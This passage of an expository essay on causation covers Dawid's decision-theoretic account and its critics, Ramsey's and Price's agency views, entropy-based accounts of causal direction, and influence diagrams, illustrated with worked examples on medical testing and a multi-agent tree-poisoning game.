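The statistician Philip Dawid thinks people can make decisions without any of these states. In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, Dawid (2021) considers a person with a headache who is deciding whether to take aspirin. To work out which choice gives the lower expected loss, she needs one probability distribution for how long the headache would last with aspirin and another for how long it would last without. How long this particular headache would last *both* with and without aspirin is irrelevant, just as the smoker did not need to know which version of the model was right.

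Dawid's account treats the bet on the coin as having no effect on winning, because the probability of winning is the same for both bets, but Heckerman and Shachter's treats the bet as a cause. Someone choosing a bet can use Dawid's account without choosing worse. Someone who has lost and wonders whether the other bet would have won needs the states in Heckerman and Shachter's account.

The data available usually come from people who chose for themselves. To relate these data to a decision, Dawid uses a *regime indicator*, a label for how a variable got its value. For smoking, S, the indicator F_S has three values:

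- F_S = 1: someone outside the system makes people smoke.
- F_S = 0: someone prevents them from smoking.
- F_S = ∅: people do whatever they would do anyway.

The indicator has no probabilities of its own, but we can still ask whether other variables depend on it. The simplest assumption is

H ⊥⊥ F_S | S,

where H is heart disease and the symbol ⊥⊥ means "is independent of". It says that the rate of heart disease among smokers is the same whether they chose to smoke or someone made them. If this were true, the 28% found among smokers would be the risk of taking up smoking.

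If exercise, E, influences smoking, the assumption is false, because people who choose to smoke exercise more than people in general. Dawid's conditions for this kind of case are

E ⊥⊥ F_S and H ⊥⊥ F_S | (E, S).

The condition on E says that making people smoke, or preventing them, does not change how many exercise. The condition on H says that, among people with the same exercise and smoking habits, it makes no difference to heart disease how the smoking came about. The risk of smoking then follows by ordinary probability:

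P(H = 1 | F_S = 1)
= Σₑ P(H = 1 | E = e, S = 1, F_S = 1) P(E = e | F_S = 1)
= Σₑ P(H = 1 | E = e, S = 1, F_S = ∅) P(E = e | F_S = ∅)
= 20% × 0.5 + 60% × 0.5 = 40%.

The step from the second line to the third uses both conditions to replace rates under intervention with rates from the data. The same calculation for F_S = 0 gives 30%. If smoking influences exercise instead, and nothing influences both smoking and heart disease, the simplest assumption holds. The smoking table fits either set of assumptions, so we still have to decide which to believe.

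Dawid explains how someone might justify them. He distinguishes the treatment a person was going to receive from the treatment actually applied. Suppose people take aspirin mostly for evening headaches, which last longer than morning ones. If someone was going to take aspirin, their headache is then likely to be a long one, even if we stop them from taking it. Simply comparing people who took aspirin with people who didn't would therefore make aspirin look worse than it is.

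The comparison is fair if, once we know the treatment applied, knowing the planned treatment does not help us predict the outcome. Dawid calls this condition *ignorability*. It may hold within groups even if it fails overall. In the smoking example, it must hold separately among people who exercise and people who do not. We cannot test it with the data, because everyone in them receives the treatment that was planned. The best reason to believe it is that a randomising device assigned the treatments.

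### Objections to Dawid's account

In *Causation and decision*, a comment on the paper, Pearl (2022) agrees that Dawid's method can answer questions about interventions, but points out that it cannot answer counterfactual ones, such as whether smoking caused a particular person's illness and many questions about the routes by which a cause works. Dawid (2024) largely accepts this limit in *Potential outcomes and decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, saying that such questions seem to require potential outcomes, variables for what would happen to the same person under each treatment.

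Pearl also argues that we need causal knowledge to write down the independences. Dawid illustrates this with two graphs. If T causes Y and nothing influences both, then Y is independent of the regime indicator F_T once we know T. If Y causes T, then Y is independent of F_T outright. Without the indicator, both graphs fit any correlation between T and Y, so we cannot tell from that correlation which independence to assume.

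Pearl thinks people store this knowledge as what "listens to" what. After 37 years of working with Dawid's notation, he still cannot tell from a list of independences whether a symbol is missing. A graph is easier to check because people can compare its arrows with what they already know, such as that roosters do not cause the sunrise. Pearl used a regime indicator in 1993 but soon dropped it because he thought the arrows already contained the information.

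In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality: Response to Pearl*, Dawid (2022) answers that his graphs encode causal assumptions from the start. He thinks Pearl's graphs encode the same assumptions but leave out the regime indicators, which makes the assumptions easier to overlook. He says that unless Pearl can explain "listening" further, it is an "obscure metaphor". He also asks why the background terms should be exactly the things that stay the same when we imagine a different choice.

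Pearl may be right that people find arrows easier to think with, but that does not show arrows are more basic. Both sides accept that data alone cannot supply the causal assumptions, and they disagree mainly about how to express those assumptions.

Dawid's approach has more difficulty with causes that nobody can manipulate. Pearl wants to say that the moon causes the tides without inventing an intervention on the moon. Dawid suggests that the regimes could be different places or circumstances instead of interventions. A medical test might have the same error rates in every hospital, and Newton's laws apply to the moon and tides as they do to a falling apple. But a relation can be stable across regimes without being causal. A barometer, for example, might predict storms equally well in every town.

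Shpitser (2022), in *Comment on "Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality"*, doubts that causal inference is mainly about helping someone decide, because many studies aim to establish a relationship of scientific interest and affect decisions only later, as part of a large body of evidence. Dawid (2022), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality: Response to Shpitser*, calls this a fair point but says it applies equally to rival theories. He adds that scientists often need to carry a finding from one setting to another, which requires the same kind of assumption about what stays constant.

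Shpitser likes the fact that Dawid's method needs interventions only on the variables someone might actually set. Suppose a hidden trait influences both smoking and heart disease, while smoking harms the heart only by damaging arteries, M. If the trait affects the arteries only through smoking, we can calculate the effect of smoking without measuring the trait:

P(H | F_S = s) = Σₘ P(m | s) Σₛ′ P(H | s′, m) P(s′).

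The factor P(m | s) gives the effect of smoking on the arteries. The inner sum compares people with different arteries but the same smoking habits, which removes the influence of the trait, and then averages over those habits. The usual proof of this "front-door formula" assumes that we can also intervene on the arteries. Shpitser and Dawid each prove it with interventions on smoking alone, so the result does not depend on whether it makes sense to set the state of someone's arteries.

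*Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (Richardson and Robins, 2023) shows that a version of Dawid's theory that includes planned treatments matches Richardson and Robins's own theory, which is based on potential outcomes. They think planned treatments must stay in the theory, and illustrate why with a rigged trial. A manufacturer finds that people who take its dietary supplement have lower cholesterol. It hires a company to run a randomised trial and makes clear that it wants the same result. The company alters the software that measures cholesterol until the trial agrees with the earlier study. Cholesterol readings among people who take the supplement are then the same whether they chose it or the trial assigned it, so Dawid's independence condition holds even though the supplement may have no effect.

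Dawid replies that a regime indicator stands for particular interventions, which the modeller has to describe. The independence would give the right prediction for someone deciding whether to take the supplement *and* have the rigged software measure the result, but it does not apply to someone deciding whether to take the supplement at home. This reply is consistent, but it requires us to know enough about the intervention to tell whether it matches the choice we face. In practice, that includes knowing whether the intervention affects the readings in some other way, which is causal knowledge.

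### Whether these accounts define causation away

Dawid's 2021 paper treats external manipulation as "an undefined primitive" that people understand well enough in practice, and Dawid does not claim to reduce causation to something else. Heckerman and Shachter go further by defining both cause and intervention. Whether their definitions reduce causation to something else depends on whether someone could work out the consequence of each act in each state without causal knowledge.

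Someone who thought that the life insurance advertised in Cartwright's letter lengthened life would give a high probability to the state "long life with a policy, short life without". Someone who knew that college teachers are healthier anyway would give that state a probability of zero. Under the definition, buying insurance is a cause of long life for the mistaken person and not for the other. The definition cannot settle which of them is right, because each has already judged what buying the policy would change.

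Heckerman and Shachter acknowledge that they assume people can easily answer limited counterfactual questions about their own choices, and they report that decision-makers are comfortable doing so. This is a sensible basis for giving advice, but it leaves one causal notion, what a choice would bring about, unexplained. They derive much else from that notion, including causes among variables nobody chooses, interventions and background terms.

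A defender could say that the relation between acts and consequences is only logical. If we describe the state as one in which a person would get heart disease if they smoked but not otherwise, the consequence of smoking follows logically. But that description already contains the causal information. If we leave that information out and describe only the person's lungs, arteries and habits, we can no longer deduce what smoking would do.

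The states must also stay the same whichever act the person chooses. If we use exercise as the state and average over it, we get the right risks only when smoking does not influence exercise. Otherwise, exercise is a consequence of the choice. We therefore need causal knowledge to decide what can count as a state. Heckerman and Shachter avoid this problem by using states that list what would happen under every act, because choosing an act does not change such a list.

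The choice may still be correlated with the state. People who buy TIAA insurance are more likely than others to be in the state "long life either way", although buying the policy does not put them in it. Heckerman and Shachter offer a proof that any variable unresponsive to a decision is also independent of it. The proof assumes that the decision is not evidence about the state, which is false of these customers. The assumption may also be doubtful for the person making the decision. Someone who suspects that a hidden trait causes both the desire to smoke and heart disease could take her own choice to smoke as evidence that she has the trait. The theorem applies to her only if she can disregard that evidence while she decides.

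## The deliberating agent and the direction of causation

The smoker can disregard this evidence if Frank Ramsey was right about what it means to make a choice. In *General Propositions and Causality* (1929), he held that a person's present choice is, for that person, "irrelevant to any past event". On his view, the smoker's choice bears only on the future for her while she is deciding, though other people can treat it as a sign of something in the past, and so can she once she has made it.

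In terms of probability, let A be an act she is considering and K anything she could find out before she acts. From her position,

P(K | A) = P(K).

An observer need not accept this equation. Suppose the hidden trait is a gene that draws people to smoking and protects their hearts, with the same figures as exercise in the smoking table. Half the population carries the gene, and so do 80% of smokers. An observer who hears that a stranger smokes should put the chance of the gene at 80% and the risk of heart disease at 28%. But a person deciding whether to smoke should leave the chance of the gene at 50% whichever act she considers. Her risk is then 40% if she smokes and 30% if she does not.

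She may have other evidence about the gene. If most people who feel a strong desire to smoke are carriers, and she feels one, she might raise the chance that she has the gene to 80% before she decides. Her risk is then 28% if she smokes and 18% if she does not. Smoking still adds 10 percentage points, because she learns nothing more about the gene from the choice itself.

Price traces the idea to a conflict between knowing and choosing. It is odd to say "I know I'll vote for Obama, but I'm still making up my mind". Ramsey extended the conflict from knowledge to degrees of belief, holding that people have no evidence about what they will choose while they are choosing. He accepted that people can wonder whether they will keep a resolution, but thought they then treat their future self as someone else.

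This does not quite establish the equation. Ramsey also held that someone can have a degree of belief in q given p without having one in p. The smoker could therefore have no view about how likely she is to smoke and still believe that, if she does, she probably has the gene. To rule this out, we have to assume that the correlation between smoking and the gene does not hold for choices made the way she is making hers. That assumption is often plausible, but philosophers dispute it in cases such as Newcomb's problem, where someone has predicted the choice in advance.

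### An answer to Russell and Cartwright

Price thinks Ramsey's idea solves Field's problem of reconciling Russell with Cartwright. Laws of association give the probabilities that an observer should use. For example, anyone who learns that a woman has bought TIAA insurance should expect her to live longer, because she is probably a college teacher. But this gives the woman no reason to buy it, because for her, signing the form is not evidence about her career so far. Cartwright was right that the observer's probabilities do not identify the effective strategies, but Price thinks that the agent's probabilities do so without causal laws, and that people talk about causes because they have to act.

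For a goal G, the agent's probability is

P(G | A) = Σₖ P(G | A, k) P(k),

where each k is a way the past might have been. Cartwright's measure has the same form, but she needed causal knowledge to list the factors to hold fixed. Here they are the facts an agent could know before deciding. Ramsey even used this idea to define the past, as what we can know about without knowing our present intentions.

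If this works, it removes the circularity in Cartwright's condition, but the formula is hard to use. Suppose medical records leave out the gene. A smoker who consults them will find the 28% figure, and to correct it she has to know that something else made the other smokers smoke. Cartwright could also ask why some correlations survive when people try to exploit them and others, such as the one between barometers and storms, do not. Price can treat this difference as a further fact about what happens when agents act, while Cartwright would take it as evidence of a causal law.

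Like Dawid, Ramsey thought people can make decisions without counterfactuals. Price mentions the psychologist Alison Gopnik's suggestion that counterfactuals are a by-product of working out what will happen if we act, a skill people also apply to choices they only imagine facing.

Russell had compared causation to the monarchy, and Price extends the comparison. A traditional monarchist thinks God gives rulers their authority, and an anarchist thinks nobody has any. A republican thinks political authority is real but created by people. Causal republicanism is the corresponding view that the notion of cause is useful, and perhaps indispensable, but comes from us and not from God or physics. Ramsey seems to have held a similar view. According to *Epilogue*, a chapter on Ramsey's pragmatism, he offered a psychological analysis of causal judgement and thought it was a mistake to look for a metaphysics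 of causation.

### Causation compared with colour

Peter Menzies and Price developed a theory of this kind in 1993. According to a familiar account of colour, red is a secondary quality, meaning that a thing is red if it would look red to a normal observer in standard conditions. Menzies and Price argued that causation is similar, except that it relates to people's experience of acting rather than seeing. Roughly, A causes B if controlling A would be a means of controlling B. Price's *Causation, Intervention and Agency* (2014) defends and partly revises the comparison.

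The theory seems to make causation depend on human beings, as if nothing had caused anything before they evolved. Menzies and Price reply that we can truly say sunsets were red before anyone could see them, because we apply our own standards when we describe the distant past. We can do the same with causes, so only the concept of causation depends on us, not the things it applies to.

Price also compares causation to the concept of a foreigner. People on either side of a border use the word "foreigner" in the same way but apply it to each other. Foreigners are real, and anyone can count them or study where they live, but who counts as one depends on who is speaking. People without tribes or nations would have no use for the word. Price thinks that, similarly, agents with the opposite sense of time would see causation running in the opposite direction, and beings who never acted would not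 need the concept.

Another difficulty is that nobody can move continental plates, yet their movement causes earthquakes. Menzies and Price answered that the plates share certain non-causal features with things people can manipulate, such as seismologists' models, so we infer that the same relation holds. Woodward objected that a small model can look right and still leave out processes that matter only at full size. To know that the model resembles the plates in the right way, we must know that the same causal processes operate in both.

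Price responds that Woodward also has to extend causal claims to places where nobody will ever intervene, such as the inside of the sun, and that whatever principles he uses are available to Menzies and Price. This is a fair answer to Woodward, but it does not help a theory meant to define causes in non-causal terms.

Price also doubts that the extension always gives a definite answer. Suppose two wormholes lead to a distant region, and clocks that arrive through one run backward in time relative to clocks that arrive through the other. What we could bring about there would depend on which wormhole we used.

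The notion of "bringing about" is itself causal, so the theory may look circular. Menzies and Price replied that people can learn the notion from examples. A child learns the word "red" from samples of red things, and learns what it is to bring something about by doing one thing and thereby achieving another. Woodward took them to mean that the concept comes from a special kind of conscious experience. Price says they meant experience of doing something, as when a school advertises for a teacher with experience and expects applicants to have taught, not merely watched.

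Price now prefers to describe his aim as explaining how creatures like us came to talk about causes, a project he calls philosophical anthropology. An anthropologist may describe early humans in causal terms, as long as those humans could start using causal words without already having the concept of causation. They had to be agents but did not have to think of themselves as agents. This approach avoids circularity by changing the question. Price concedes that if we ask what a world must contain for there to be causes, an answer that mentions agency is like saying that bricks are made from a special kind of brick.

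### Interventions without agents

Woodward thinks a theory of causation can leave out agents, since his conditions for an intervention do not mention them and some free acts do not meet those conditions. For example, an experimenter in a badly designed trial might unconsciously give a drug to the healthier patients.

Price accepts this point and finds a parallel in colour. A shopper learns not to trust the colour of a tie under unusual lighting. In both cases, people start with judgements that are usually right and learn when to correct them. Woodward describes causal learning similarly. He thinks people assume by default that their voluntary acts are interventions, which works well enough for someone trying an unfamiliar light switch, or for a baby with a mobile tied to one leg. Agency may therefore explain where causal thinking starts, but to say which acts are misleading, we still need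 something like Woodward's conditions, which are themselves causal.

Woodward also asks why animals would distinguish causes from correlations if the world contained only correlations. Price replies that nothing in the physical world marks one place as "here" or one moment as "now" either, yet a creature without these notions could not use a map to get anywhere.

Woodward himself allows a small subjective element in causal claims. Suppose a patient dies for lack of antibiotics. A stranger in a distant city could have brought some, but we do not count the stranger's failure to visit as a cause, because we do not regard the visit as a serious possibility. Price takes this as an everyday example of how causal claims depend on a point of view.

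Price's main argument that the direction of causation depends on the agent involves creatures in a part of the universe where entropy increases in the opposite direction in time. They would probably remember what we call the future and plan for what we call the past. Where we say that A causes B, they would say that B causes A. If their view is as good as ours, Price concludes, the direction of causation is a matter of perspective.

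Ismael grants that such creatures are possible but denies that the conclusion follows. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where a different chemical looks and tastes like water and plays the same part in people's lives. Most philosophers say that this chemical is not water, even if the inhabitants call it "water". Similarly, if "cause" refers to the relation that guides *our* decisions, the reversed creatures are using the word for something else. Ismael suggests that physics contains many equally real relations, and that facts about us explain why this one interests us, though whether it holds between two events is not up to us.

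*Pragmatist Realism about Causation* (DeWitt 2026) defends a position of this kind. Pragmatists explain a concept by what people use it for, and some philosophers have thought that a pragmatist about causation must agree with Price about perspective. DeWitt argues that Price's case rests on an unacceptable premise. Drawing on Woodward, DeWitt proposes that human concerns and practices determine which relation we pick out as causation, but that the relation itself is objective. People hang mosquito nets because they care about malaria, but the nets would reduce it whether or not anyone cared. DeWitt also argues that Ismael's view is compatible with this realism.

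Price could accept much of this, since he has said that foreigners are real. He and Ismael still disagree about whether the reversed creatures would share our concept of a cause. That question is about meaning, and no experiment could settle it.

### Why effects come later

Price (2023), in *The Direction of Causation*, distinguishes two things a theory has to explain. The first is that if A causes B, then B does not cause A. The second is that effects never, or almost never, come before their causes. Ramsey's idea helps with the first, but he simply asserted that our choices are irrelevant to the whole past. Russell had suggested that the past seems different from the future because we remember it, but we remember only a little of the past and know some of the future in other ways.

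Price, in *The practical arrow*, explains the order in time with an invented correlation between growing up in Berlin and craving a certain kind of doughnut as an adult. We test each variable by imagining that an agent controls it:

1. An agent decides to raise a child in Berlin. The craving still tends to follow, so the correlation survives and the childhood counts as a cause of the craving.
2. An agent finds a way to produce the craving directly in an adult. The agent's action now comes just before the craving, in place of its usual history, and the adult may have grown up anywhere. The correlation breaks, so the craving is not a cause of the childhood.

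In both tests the agent deliberates before acting, so the action disrupts the variable's usual connections to what comes before it and leaves its connections to what comes after intact. An agent who deliberated in the opposite direction in time would disrupt the later connections instead. Price concludes that causes precede effects because all the agents we know of deliberate in the same direction in time.

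He stresses that this depends on being an agent rather than just an observer. For example, an angel who sat on a woman's shoulder in Berlin and could watch her but never act might reasonably hope to see her choose the doughnut, as a sign that she grew up in the city. But it would make no sense for the woman herself to choose it in order to have grown up there, even if she had forgotten where she grew up.

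Price thinks there could be exceptions, because of an argument that Michael Dummett published in 1964. If an agent can find out about an event before acting, she cannot consistently treat it as depending on her choice, since she could check and then do the opposite. This rules out trying to win yesterday's lottery. But there may be past events that nobody could know about before acting, and trying to influence those would be coherent. Dummett was thinking of prayers about things that have already happened. Price believes such exceptions may matter in quantum mechanics, where influence might run forward to a later event and from there back to an earlier one. He admits that this view is not popular.

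Dummett himself thought that the direction of causation reflects something objective in nature, which even an intelligent tree could notice. Suppose such trees watched a world in which apples rolled along the ground, bounced, and leapt up and attached themselves to branches. Nothing earlier would explain why an apple started rolling when it did, so the trees would have to explain events by what came later, whereas in our world they would explain them by what came earlier. Dummett thought their concept of cause would be thinner than ours but would still have a direction.

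### The low-entropy past

Ismael (2023), in *Reflections on the asymmetry of causation*, looks for this objective direction in thermodynamics. The argument takes three assumptions from the philosopher David Albert:

- The laws of motion are Newton's.
- Given the large-scale state of a system, equal volumes of the microscopic states compatible with it are equally probable.
- The universe was once in a state of very low entropy. Albert calls this the past hypothesis.

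Only the past hypothesis distinguishes the past from the future. Consider a cup of coffee with half-mixed cream. Almost all the microscopic states that fit this description lead to better-mixed coffee. Since the laws are symmetric in time, almost all of them also come from better-mixed coffee, which would mean that the cream had been separating by itself. The past hypothesis excludes those histories. In the ones that remain, the cream was less mixed earlier, and before that someone poured it in, so the half-mixed cream is a record of the pouring.

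Ismael then asks what an action could change. Let M be the present large-scale state of the surroundings and L the low-entropy past. Together they fix, with overwhelming probability, every past event that has left a large-scale trace. If B is such an event and A is an act, such as walking across a beach, then

P(B | A, M, L) ≈ P(B | M, L).

The present state screens off an agent's act from the past, but no final low-entropy condition screens it off from the future. For example, if the agent takes a walk, footprints are much more probable an hour later than if she doesn't. Ismael describes the effects of an action as future records of it.

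The result holds even if we define interventions to cut a variable's ties to its future instead of its past. As long as we hold the low-entropy past fixed, changing the variable still would not alter anything earlier. Ismael therefore thinks Pearl's claim that causal direction comes from how we divide up the universe is incomplete.

Commenting on another of Ismael's papers, Price objects that evidential links in physics run in both directions, and that Ismael has explained why we can affect the future but not why we cannot affect the past. The screening-off argument partly answers this objection. If the woman's papers and accent already show where she grew up, her choice of doughnut adds no further evidence. But suppose the only remaining trace of her childhood is some microscopic detail in her brain that inclines her to choose the doughnut. Her choice could still be evidence about her childhood,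 and we would need something like Ramsey's idea to explain why she should not act on that evidence.

Price also imagines agents who intervene in a virtual world where entropy falls as they act. Their influence would follow the direction of their own deliberation, not that of entropy in the virtual world. Ismael could reply that the computer running this world gives off heat, so entropy still rises from the agents' actions to the results.

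Ismael takes more seriously the worry that the asymmetry appears only in the large-scale description. A creature that could see every particle would find no direction in the laws, so perhaps we find one only because our senses are coarse. Mathematically, we can group the microscopic states in a way that reverses the direction, but the states in each group would be wildly scattered. Ismael thinks the useful question is whether any *physical* creature could sense and act on the world in terms of such groups.

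### A physical model of an agent

Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel (2021), in *Causal asymmetry from the perspective of a causal agent*, describe a simple agent that need not be human or even alive. It draws on an outside source of low-entropy energy, like a battery, and has three main parts:

| Part | What it does | Why it cannot run in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Actuator | Does work on the world | It loses free energy (energy available for work) when it acts, and releases heat |
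| Sensor | Registers the work that the world does on it | It gains free energy from a signal, and releases heat when it returns to its ready state |
| Learning machine | Models how sensor readings depend on actions | It becomes more orderly as it learns, and releases heat |

When the actuator does something, the learning machine receives a copy of the record and predicts what the sensor will register. It compares the prediction with the actual reading, adjusts itself to reduce the error, and repeats this until its predictions are good enough. By then it contains a working model of how the actuator's actions relate to what the sensor registers afterwards. Perfect learning would violate the third law of thermodynamics. Learning also requires some noise, and in a classical machine, less noise means slower learning.

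All three parts rely on processes that increase entropy overall, so the agent can act only towards what we call the future and learn only about what we call the past. Evans and colleagues use this to explain why causation runs in the same direction as entropy increase, time, and the step from deliberation to action. They do not assume that time has one direction throughout the universe. If entropy increased in opposite directions in two regions, agents in those regions would disagree about which events were causes.

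What the agent can learn also depends on how it is built. An agent with just a light source and a light detector would discover only relations involving light. Agents with the same kinds of parts should arrive at the same model, within some margin of error, and Evans and colleagues regard this agreement as a form of objectivity. This may not satisfy Woodward. If every agent of some kind had a clock that made it open a blind at dawn, they would all find that the room warmed up afterwards, and might all attribute the warming to the blind even though it came mostly from the air outside.

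Ismael relies on the same model to argue that no physical agent could have a sense of time that runs against the increase of entropy around it. Ismael also asks why there are agents at all, and compares them to the turbines in a dam. A turbine turns with the current because of how it is made, and people build turbines because there is a current to exploit. In the same way, animals evolved to use the records that a low-entropy past makes available, such as the signs of a recent lion hunt that a deer can read. Detailed microscopic information would rarely help them, because they would also need to know about every particle that might interfere.

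On Ismael's account, influence would run from past to future even in a region where no agents had evolved, as long as entropy was increasing there. Evans and colleagues think that causation requires agents of some kind, though not necessarily human ones.

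## Influence diagrams as models of a decision

Anyone who models a particular decision can leave that dispute open. The model has to include what the agent can choose, what the agent knows when choosing, what else is uncertain, and how good each outcome would be. An influence diagram combines these in a directed acyclic graph with three kinds of node:

- A chance node (usually an oval) is a variable the agent does not choose, such as whether a patient is ill.
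- A decision node (a rectangle) is a variable whose value the agent chooses.
- A utility node (a diamond) measures how good the outcome is for the agent. If there are several, we add up their values.

An arrow from a variable into a decision node is an information arrow, which means that the agent knows the variable's value when making the decision. An arrow from a variable into a utility node means that the utility depends on that variable. An arrow into a chance node can represent either probabilistic dependence or causal influence.

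A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an act based on what it observes. We write π(a | r) for the probability that the agent chooses act a after observing r. The expected utility of a policy is the average utility it leads to, with each outcome weighted by its probability. An optimal policy has the highest expected utility.

### A test before treatment

Here is an illustration with made-up figures. A doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient who has a 30% chance of having a disease. A test detects the disease in 90% of ill patients and gives a false alarm in 20% of healthy ones. The doctor sees the test result but not the disease. The utilities are:

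| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 80 | 90 |
| Untreated | 0 | 100 |

Arrows run from the disease to the test result, from the result to the treatment decision, and from both the disease and the treatment to the utility. Writing i for the disease, r for the result and a for the treatment, the expected utility of a policy is

EU(π) = Σ P(i) P(r | i) π(a | r) U(a, i),

where the sum runs over all values of i, r and a. To find the best policy, we can take each result separately:

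- **Positive:** 27% of patients are ill and test positive, and 14% are healthy and test positive. A patient with a positive result therefore has a 27/41, or 66%, chance of being ill. Treating is worth 83.4 on average, and not treating is worth 34.1.
- **Negative:** 3% of patients are ill and test negative, and 56% are healthy and test negative. The chance of illness is 3/59, or 5%. Treating is worth 89.5, and not treating is worth 94.9.

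The best policy is to treat only after a positive result. It is worth 0.41 × 83.4 + 0.59 × 94.9 = 90.2. Treating everyone is worth 87, treating no one 70, and treating only after a negative result 66.8. A doctor who picked one of these policies at random would get an average of their values, which cannot be more than 90.2.

### Dependence or causal influence

Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, the practice of helping people with difficult choices. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagrams*, complained that mathematical descriptions are hard to understand for the many people not trained in them. They wrote the paper as a technical report in 1981. According to Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor*, readers had to track down copies until the journal *Decision Analysis* published it.

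In these original diagrams, arrows into chance nodes represent only probabilistic dependence. We could therefore reverse the arrow between the disease and the test result. We would start with the 41% chance of a positive result, then give the chance of disease after each result, which is 66% after a positive and 5% after a negative. The joint probabilities, the best policy and its value would all stay the same.

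We can solve a decision without reading the arrows between chance nodes causally. We only need the probabilities of whatever affects utility, given each act and each observation. Heckerman and Shachter agree that an ordinary influence diagram is adequate for this. But the probabilities have to be right for someone making this choice, so the numbers must contain causal knowledge. The utility of 80 for treating an ill patient, for example, already includes a judgement about how well the treatment works. If that judgement came from a hospital that treats only its sickest patients, we could solve the diagram just as easily and get the wrong answer.

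Heckerman and Shachter also show that the arrows in an ordinary diagram don't always match causes as they define them. Suppose that, in their example of the doctor's advice, a gene influences both whether patients follow the advice and how they react to the drug. Among patients who took the drug, those who did so against advice are more likely to have certain versions of the gene. If the diagram leaves out the gene, it needs an arrow from advice to recovery, even if the advice affects recovery only through the drug. Conversely, in their example of a bet on a fair coin, the diagram needs no arrow from the bet to winning, although they count the bet as a cause of winning.

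Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, assume that the arrows do follow the causal structure of the environment, and call such a diagram a causal influence diagram. A *structural causal influence model* adds a background term for every node and a function for every node except the decision. The background terms are independent, and the decision's own term allows a policy to include an element of chance. Dawid proposed models of this kind in 2002 under a different name. For the medical example, let I be 1 if the patient is ill and R be 1 if the result is positive:

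I ← 1 if Uᵢ < 0.3, otherwise 0

R ← 1 if Uᵣ < 0.2 + 0.7I, otherwise 0

Each background term is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The table gives the utility, and the treatment A has no equation.

The causal reading lets us work out what would happen if something other than the decision changed. Suppose the testing machine breaks and always shows a negative result, and the doctor doesn't notice. If we replace the equation for R with a constant negative result, 30% of patients are still ill and the doctor treats nobody, so the policy is worth 70. If we reversed the arrow and read it causally, we would conclude that the broken machine reduces the rate of disease to 5% and that the policy is worth 94.9.

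We can also use the functions to answer counterfactual questions, such as what fraction of the ill patients who test positive and get treatment would have got it even if they had been healthy. These patients all have a Uᵣ below 0.9, and those with a Uᵣ below 0.2 would have tested positive even if healthy, so the answer is 0.2/0.9, or about 22%.

Everitt and colleagues note that the arrows need not be causal for their results about which observations are worth having, though they must be causal for their results about which variables an agent would gain by influencing.

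### A variable without a rule

A decision node differs from an ordinary variable because the model doesn't specify how it gets its value. Some questions therefore have no answer until we specify a policy. In the medical example, 30% of patients are ill under every policy, but the share who get treatment depends on the policy and could be 0%, 41% or 100%. Adding a policy supplies the missing equation and turns the model into an ordinary structural causal model, in which we can intervene on any variable, including the treatment.

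Choosing a policy differs from intervening because a policy supplies a rule where there was none, while the intervention do(A = 1) overrides an existing rule. An influence diagram assigns no probabilities to the agent's acts, which fits well with Ramsey's view that people have no degrees of belief about what they will choose while they are choosing.

Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021) point out in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* that a policy need not be good. Decision analysts calculate the optimal policy to recommend it. Everitt and colleagues use the same calculation to predict how a machine-learning system will behave after training, so their predictions depend on training having produced a near-optimal policy.

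The diagram also doesn't specify how a policy would respond to changes elsewhere. A doctor who knew that the machine was broken would ignore it and treat everyone, which is worth 87 instead of 70. To represent this difference, we need mechanism variables, which stand for the rules themselves.

### Several agents

*Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) extends the diagrams to several agents by assigning each decision and utility node to one of them. In the paper's example, Alice wants to build a patio, but her neighbour Bob's tree blocks the ocean view. She first decides whether to poison the tree. Bob can see whether the tree is sick, but not whether she poisoned it, and decides whether to call a tree doctor. Alice sees whether the doctor comes and then decides whether to build.

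Koller and Milch give no figures for this example, so these are invented:

- The tree gets sick with a probability of 80% if Alice poisons it and 10% if she does not.
- A sick tree dies with a probability of 75% without a doctor and 25% with one. A healthy tree survives.
- Bob values the tree at 100, and the doctor costs him 20.
- The patio is worth 50 to Alice if the tree dies and −10 if it survives. Poisoning the tree costs her 5.

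We can solve the decisions one at a time, starting with Bob's:

1. If the tree is sick, calling the doctor gives Bob 75 − 20 = 55, and not calling gives him 25. He therefore calls the doctor if the tree is sick and not otherwise.
2. If the doctor comes, Alice can infer that the tree is sick and has a 25% chance of dying. Building is then worth 0.25 × 50 − 0.75 × 10 = 5, so she builds. If no doctor comes, the tree is healthy and she does not build.
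3. Poisoning the tree is worth 0.8 × 5 − 5 = −1 to Alice, and leaving it alone is worth 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. She leaves it alone.

These policies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent could do better by changing only their own policy. If Bob never called a doctor, a poisoned tree would have a 60% chance of dying. Poisoning it and building would then be worth 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 10 − 5 = 21 to Alice, and she would do both. Koller and Milch say that her decision about poison *strategically relies* on Bob's decision, because she needs to know his policy to find her best one. Bob's decision does not rely on hers, because he can see whether the tree is sick and doesn't care why.

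Koller and Milch prove that a test based on d-separation finds every case in which one decision could rely on another, given the shape of the diagram. This can save a lot of computation. In one of their examples, landowners along a new road choose what to build, and each cares about only a few neighbours. With four landowners, a standard method would need a table with about 4.7 × 10²⁷ entries. Koller and Milch solved the game for 34 landowners in under 90 minutes by splitting it into pairs of neighbours.

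Sometimes two decisions depend on each other. In an example from Hammond and colleagues, a worker who may be hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university. An algorithm then decides whether to hire the worker, based only on whether they went. What a degree indicates about a worker depends on which workers get one, which in turn depends on how the algorithm responds to degrees. We therefore have to solve the two decisions together, and there may be more than one equilibrium. Hammond and colleagues define subgames within the diagrams, which lets them discard equilibria that depend on threats nobody would carry out.

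### Joining models together

The same test can show when a single agent's long decision problem splits into parts. In *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, Benthall and Lujan (2026) allow a model to have open inputs, which are variables with neither an equation nor a probability distribution. We can join two models by using variables from the first as inputs to the second. Benthall and Lujan call these shared variables the bridge.

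In their simplest example, a consumer lives for two periods. She starts with a balance b₁ and income y₁, spends c₁, and saves the rest at a rate of return R. Her savings are the bridge. In the second period she has income y₂ and nothing left to save for, so she spends everything. Once we know this, only the first decision remains:

maximise u(c₁) + β u(R(b₁ + y₁ − c₁) + y₂),

where u is the utility of spending and β is how much she values the second period relative to the first.

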